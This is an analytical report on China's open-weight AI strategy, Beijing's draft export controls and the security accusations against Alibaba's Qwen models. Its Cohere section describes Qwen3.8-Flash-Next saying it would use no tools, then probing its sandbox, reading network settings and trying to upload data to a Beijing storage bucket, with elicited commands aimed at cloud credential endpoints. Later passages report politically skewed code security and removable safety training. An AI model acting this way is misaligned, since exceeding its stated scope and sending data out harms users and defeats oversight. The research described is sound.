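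The argument is persuasive about China's aims. In the "AI + manufacturing" opinions, officials openly say they want to make China a "manufacturing powerhouse". Luong has less evidence that the second loop is already working on a large scale. She cites a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repairs by 20%, but also an article by Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". A factory that collects valuable data has little reason to give it to Alibaba or a competitor.

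The second loop also gives Beijing no strong reason to share models with foreigners. A foreign company that runs Qwen on its own servers, as Airbnb does, sends no data back. Foreign developers contribute to the first loop when they publish their improvements, but most of the industrial benefit would remain if only Chinese companies had the models.

Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips. Her reading is compatible with Jin and colleagues' because US controls could have made openness attractive and Chinese industry could still benefit most. If Beijing supports openness mainly because Chinese labs are behind, its support should weaken as they catch up.

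### What Reuters reported in July 2026

The first serious sign of such a change came on 7 July 2026, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent the past month talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), cited two sources who said the talks covered both open and closed models. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that the State Council put in charge of coordinating AI+, also took part.

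The report relies on three anonymous sources, and neither the agencies nor the companies responded to it. Two sources said officials were still discussing the scope of any limits and might apply them only to future models. Only one described proposals to treat theft of AI technology as a national security offence and to restrict who could fund AI start-ups.

Reuters also mentioned a more specific scheme, which Chinese legal experts had proposed at a roundtable in May. It would divide open-source AI into three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the scheme was not government policy. Open weights would be difficult to keep within China, because anyone there who downloaded a model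 could upload it for the rest of the world. Keeping a model in China would therefore probably mean not publishing it at all.

Officials had some reason to worry, because the US government had just restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models over their hacking abilities. Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities feared Washington would use one of those models, Mythos, against China. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes Beijing as torn between spreading its models widely and containing the dangers of the strongest ones.

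The talks did not stop Chinese companies from releasing large models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, within days of the report. Alibaba published its reduced version of Qwen3.8-Max in August, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* recounts that leaders of Chinese labs said in July that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. They would have had little to gain from saying otherwise in public, but their labs' releases support the claim.

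### The export controls proposed in October

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained the same day how the rules would treat different ways of taking a model abroad.

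| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already put the technology in the public domain, for example as open source | No controls |
| Releases AI technology on the list as open source | Automatic licence or similar easy terms |
| Sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an API or app | No controls on the model technology |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export controls apply |
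| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Controls apply, with an automatic licence possible |
| Exports technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Prohibited |

The draft is more favorable to open models than the July report suggested. A company that publishes weights would face an easier process than one that privately installs the same model for a foreign bank. The spokesperson said that officials wanted to encourage open source and that approval would be almost immediate. The announcement doesn't include the proposals on theft and start-up funding.

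But even an automatic licence would give officials advance notice of a release and a chance to intervene if they later changed their minds. A temporary version of that system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad, and to state the recipient, the country and the intended use. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The speed suggests registration was not much of an obstacle for them.

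The ministry also promised easier terms for exports that support cooperation among WAICO's members. That is consistent with Beijing's promises to the Global South, but less consistent with the description of AI as a public good for everyone, since no major Western democracy has joined WAICO. Western companies could still use open weights and APIs. They would find it harder to get a restricted closed model installed on their own servers, which a company worried about its data would probably want if Alibaba didn't publish the weights.

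The public comment period closed on 15 November, less than two weeks after the Wuzhen summit opened, and the ministries still had to adopt a final list before the licensing rules could take effect. Their hardest question is how to classify general-purpose models that are good at hacking. The draft bans exports of technology for generating malicious code and restricts technology for finding software vulnerabilities, but a strong coding model may be able to do both. If officials applied the ban to such models, the easy terms for open source would do little for the labs that build them.

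## How do Alibaba and Chinese officials answer the security accusations?

Most of the security accusations against Qwen come from US officials or from AI companies that compete with Alibaba. Alibaba has a good answer to the oldest accusation, that using a Chinese model sends data to China. The Chinese replies to accusations about how the models behave and how Chinese labs built them are weaker, and some of these accusations seem to have no reply.

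### Data reaching China

Governments first made this charge against DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025 and stored users' conversations on servers in China. Australia banned it from government devices the next month, and several South Korean ministries blocked it. China's Foreign Ministry replied that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. It also accused other governments of stretching the concept of national security too far. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

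The Foreign Ministry's promise is weaker than it sounds because it covers only illegal collection. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a company could hand over data without breaking Chinese law, as foreign governments fear.

At Wuzhen, Tsai described hearing complaints in Europe about closed models and said that a company can keep its data safe by running an open model in its own data centre, 李 reports. This answer doesn't depend on trusting Chinese law. The two House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models largely agree with Tsai. They concluded that a company that hosts the models on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China, according to IANS. Their conclusion is strong support for his argument because the committees' chairmen are harsh critics of Chinese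 AI. But the argument applies only to models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't cover Qwen4-Max.

### The upload attempt in Cohere's test

Self-hosting also keeps data in-house only if the model doesn't send it out. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere challenged that assumption in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a blog post about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's August preview of the Qwen 4 design.

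*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere asked the model for a rule that would detect malicious downloads. The task came from a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing.

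The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, but Cohere calculates that there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million agent actions in that time.

To find the trigger, Cohere supplied the start of the model's network command and had the model finish it hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the command targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this method steers the model towards the behaviour. That is true of the percentages, which don't show how often the model would start such a command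 on its own, but the model made the original upload attempt without any such help.

Ordinary training could explain the behaviour. Companies train agents by having them practise tasks in thousands of simulated computer environments and rewarding them for finishing. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that if those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic reviewed the logs Cohere published and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It sells its own models to governments, so it stands to gain if those governments become warier of Qwen.

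A training quirk is a much more likely cause than spying, since a spy would have little use for a placeholder string. For a hospital, though, an accidental upload of patient records would be about as bad as a deliberate one. The hospital could prevent it by blocking the model's outgoing connections, as Cohere did, but many agents need internet access for their tasks.

Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). English-language news coverage up to early December doesn't seem to include a later reply. Tsai gave his Wuzhen speech eight days after Cohere's post, and 李's report on the speech doesn't mention the test.

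### Censorship and insecure code

Blocking a model's network access does not address what is in its answers. A downloaded Qwen model keeps the tendencies from its training wherever it runs.

Political censorship is the best-documented of these habits. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes research showing that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Later in October 2026, the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the answers (86.7%) censored. After Interpretic altered Qwen's weights, the number of censored answers fell to four. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Interpretic doesn't say which model did the judging or whether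 a person checked any of the results.

The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the censorship is almost certainly real. Interpretic took its questions from an academic paper published in February 2026, which found that Chinese models refused more political questions than non-Chinese models and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

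The evidence about computer code is newer and more limited. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and fixes open-weight models for other organisations, had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the client. It then ran standard attacks on the apps. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the apps written for a US defence contractor, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. When the client was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, nearly half of the apps exposed every user's private data to anyone with a login, compared with about a third when the client was neutral.

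Hirundo tested only one model on one task. It chose the task that had shown the clearest gap of the 11 in an earlier sample, which probably exaggerates the problem. Hirundo also says it can't tell whether anyone created the gap deliberately. In one comparison, its repaired version of the model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for the neutral client, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation, not the country. Both Hirundo and Interpretic publish modified Qwen models as fixes for the faults they measured, so bad results help promote their work. By 1 November, no independent replication of either study and no response from the Qwen team had appeared.

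Chinese law is enough to explain the censorship without assuming a covert plan. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid public AI services in mainland China from generating content that incites subversion of state power. The rules don't cover services offered only abroad and don't specifically mention publishing model weights. But Alibaba would have to train a separate version without the restrictions for foreign users, which would cost money and might annoy the Chinese government.

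Qwen's best defence here is that its weights are public, so outsiders could measure the censorship and remove most of it, which a customer can't do with a closed model. But customers have to know about a fault before they can fix it, and few would notice that a model writes slightly weaker code for certain clients.

### Distillation and the fake accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accounts held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, focused on software engineering and the reasoning that agents need.

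China's Commerce Ministry has responded for Chinese AI companies in general. In July, after US officials reportedly considered sanctions over distillation, the ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies had also distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026). US law enforcement agencies made the distillation accusation formally on 8 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry replied the next day that distillation was a common and neutral technique. The ministry offered to discuss AI with the US government but promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

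Liu Chang, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the US complaints a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack*, 2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the comparison with American companies does not address Anthropic's complaint. Alibaba's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download a Qwen model and train another model on its answers. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic accuses the Qwen operators of using fake accounts to get access. As reported by Chinese state media, neither ministry statement mentions the accounts.

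In July the ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones. That is weak evidence against distillation, because a lab can train its next model on the outputs of American models already on sale.

Anthropic's accusation also has limits, because the company competes with Alibaba and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest American models' outputs. These findings make the general charge more credible but don't establish what Alibaba did.

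### Alibaba and the Chinese military

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba was helping the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it completely false.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had put Alibaba on its 188-entry list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon asserts that Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

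Alibaba sued later that month. It told the court that it has an independent board, holds no military licence and has no relationship with the commission. It has to follow the ministry's rules, but so does every company operating in China, including American ones. "A regulator is not an affiliate," Alibaba wrote. A spokesperson also denied that the company was "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026).

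This is a direct and fairly strong answer to the Pentagon's stated reasons, because if complying with a ministry's rules made a company a military affiliate, almost every firm in China would qualify. Courts have ruled both ways in similar cases. The Chinese drone maker DJI lost its challenge in 2025 and has appealed, while the biotech company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction in August 2026.

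Alibaba has had some success in court. A judge granted it a reprieve in July (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*). In October another ruling stopped the government from denying companies Pentagon contracts because they work with Alibaba's lobbyists. But Alibaba was still on the list in late October, and its lawsuit was continuing (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). From 2027 the restrictions are due to extend to listed companies' products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers.

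None of this shows whether the Chinese military uses Qwen. IANS reports that the House committees found a July tender for a military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. It is unclear whether Qwen was one of those models. Anyone, including the military, can download an open-weight model, so military use of Qwen would not prove that Alibaba had helped, and Alibaba can't promise that the military doesn't use it.

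### Dependence and the comparison with Huawei

The House committees' broadest accusation is that China offers cheap models to make American companies dependent on them. The committees announced their findings in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whose full title accuses China of trying to get US companies "addicted".

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner mainly compare Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that AI models will be harder to find than radio equipment, because companies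 can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

The committees have a good example in Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The model's origin became public only after an independent developer recognised it. The committees want an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models are inside a product, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the hawkish think tank FDD, supports their argument, saying that companies will always neglect security to reduce upfront costs (Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

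The Huawei comparison is more convincing about the difficulty of finding Chinese models than about the difficulty of removing them. A downloaded model keeps working if its maker cuts off contact, and replacing it doesn't involve changing equipment on cell towers. DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one model but could give up most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. Dependence on future releases is the more serious problem, given Alibaba's new licence terms and Beijing's talks on limiting foreign access.

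English-language coverage up to early December doesn't seem to include a reply to the House report from the Chinese embassy or the Foreign Ministry, though either may have responded in Chinese. The Commerce Ministry had pointed out in July that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Their appeal is good evidence that the models are useful, which the committees accept. It is also some evidence of dependence, since the start-ups say losing access would make American companies less competitive. Tsai gave a better reply in Paris, where he advised against relying on a single source.

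### What Qwen's own project leader concedes

Chinese developers are sometimes franker about the risks than Chinese officials. On a panel at Wuzhen on 3 November, Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team said that open models have security problems that closed ones don't, according to China Youth Daily. Liu said that once a model is released, copies spread and its developer can't recall them or repair faults online. An open model also lacks the outside filters that a company can add to its own service, so it depends mostly on the safety training in its weights. Liu added that anyone who has the weights can look for ways around that training.

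The House committees say much the same about an open model from Z.ai, which they call by its old name, Zhipu. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and the committees say anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Liu nevertheless opposed a scheme that would restrict access to the most capable models and leave the weakest open to all. He argued that people may be underestimating today's models, and that new training methods could unlock abilities in them years after release. He preferred laws and industry standards to grading individual models.

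He has a point that a grade given at release may soon be out of date. But if developers can't recall a model and may have underestimated it, they have more reason to be cautious before publishing the weights. Laws against misuse would also do little to stop a criminal in another country who already has a copy.

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, replied that closed models carry risks too, including deliberate misuse, and that many companies now limit what their open models can do. Liu added that openness lets more researchers study a model's safety and lets defenders run capable models themselves. The October tests support Liu's point about safety research. Because Interpretic and Cohere had their own copies, Interpretic could alter Qwen's weights and Cohere could watch Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sealed environment. Alibaba can use such findings to train a better model, but it can't make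 people replace the copies they already have.
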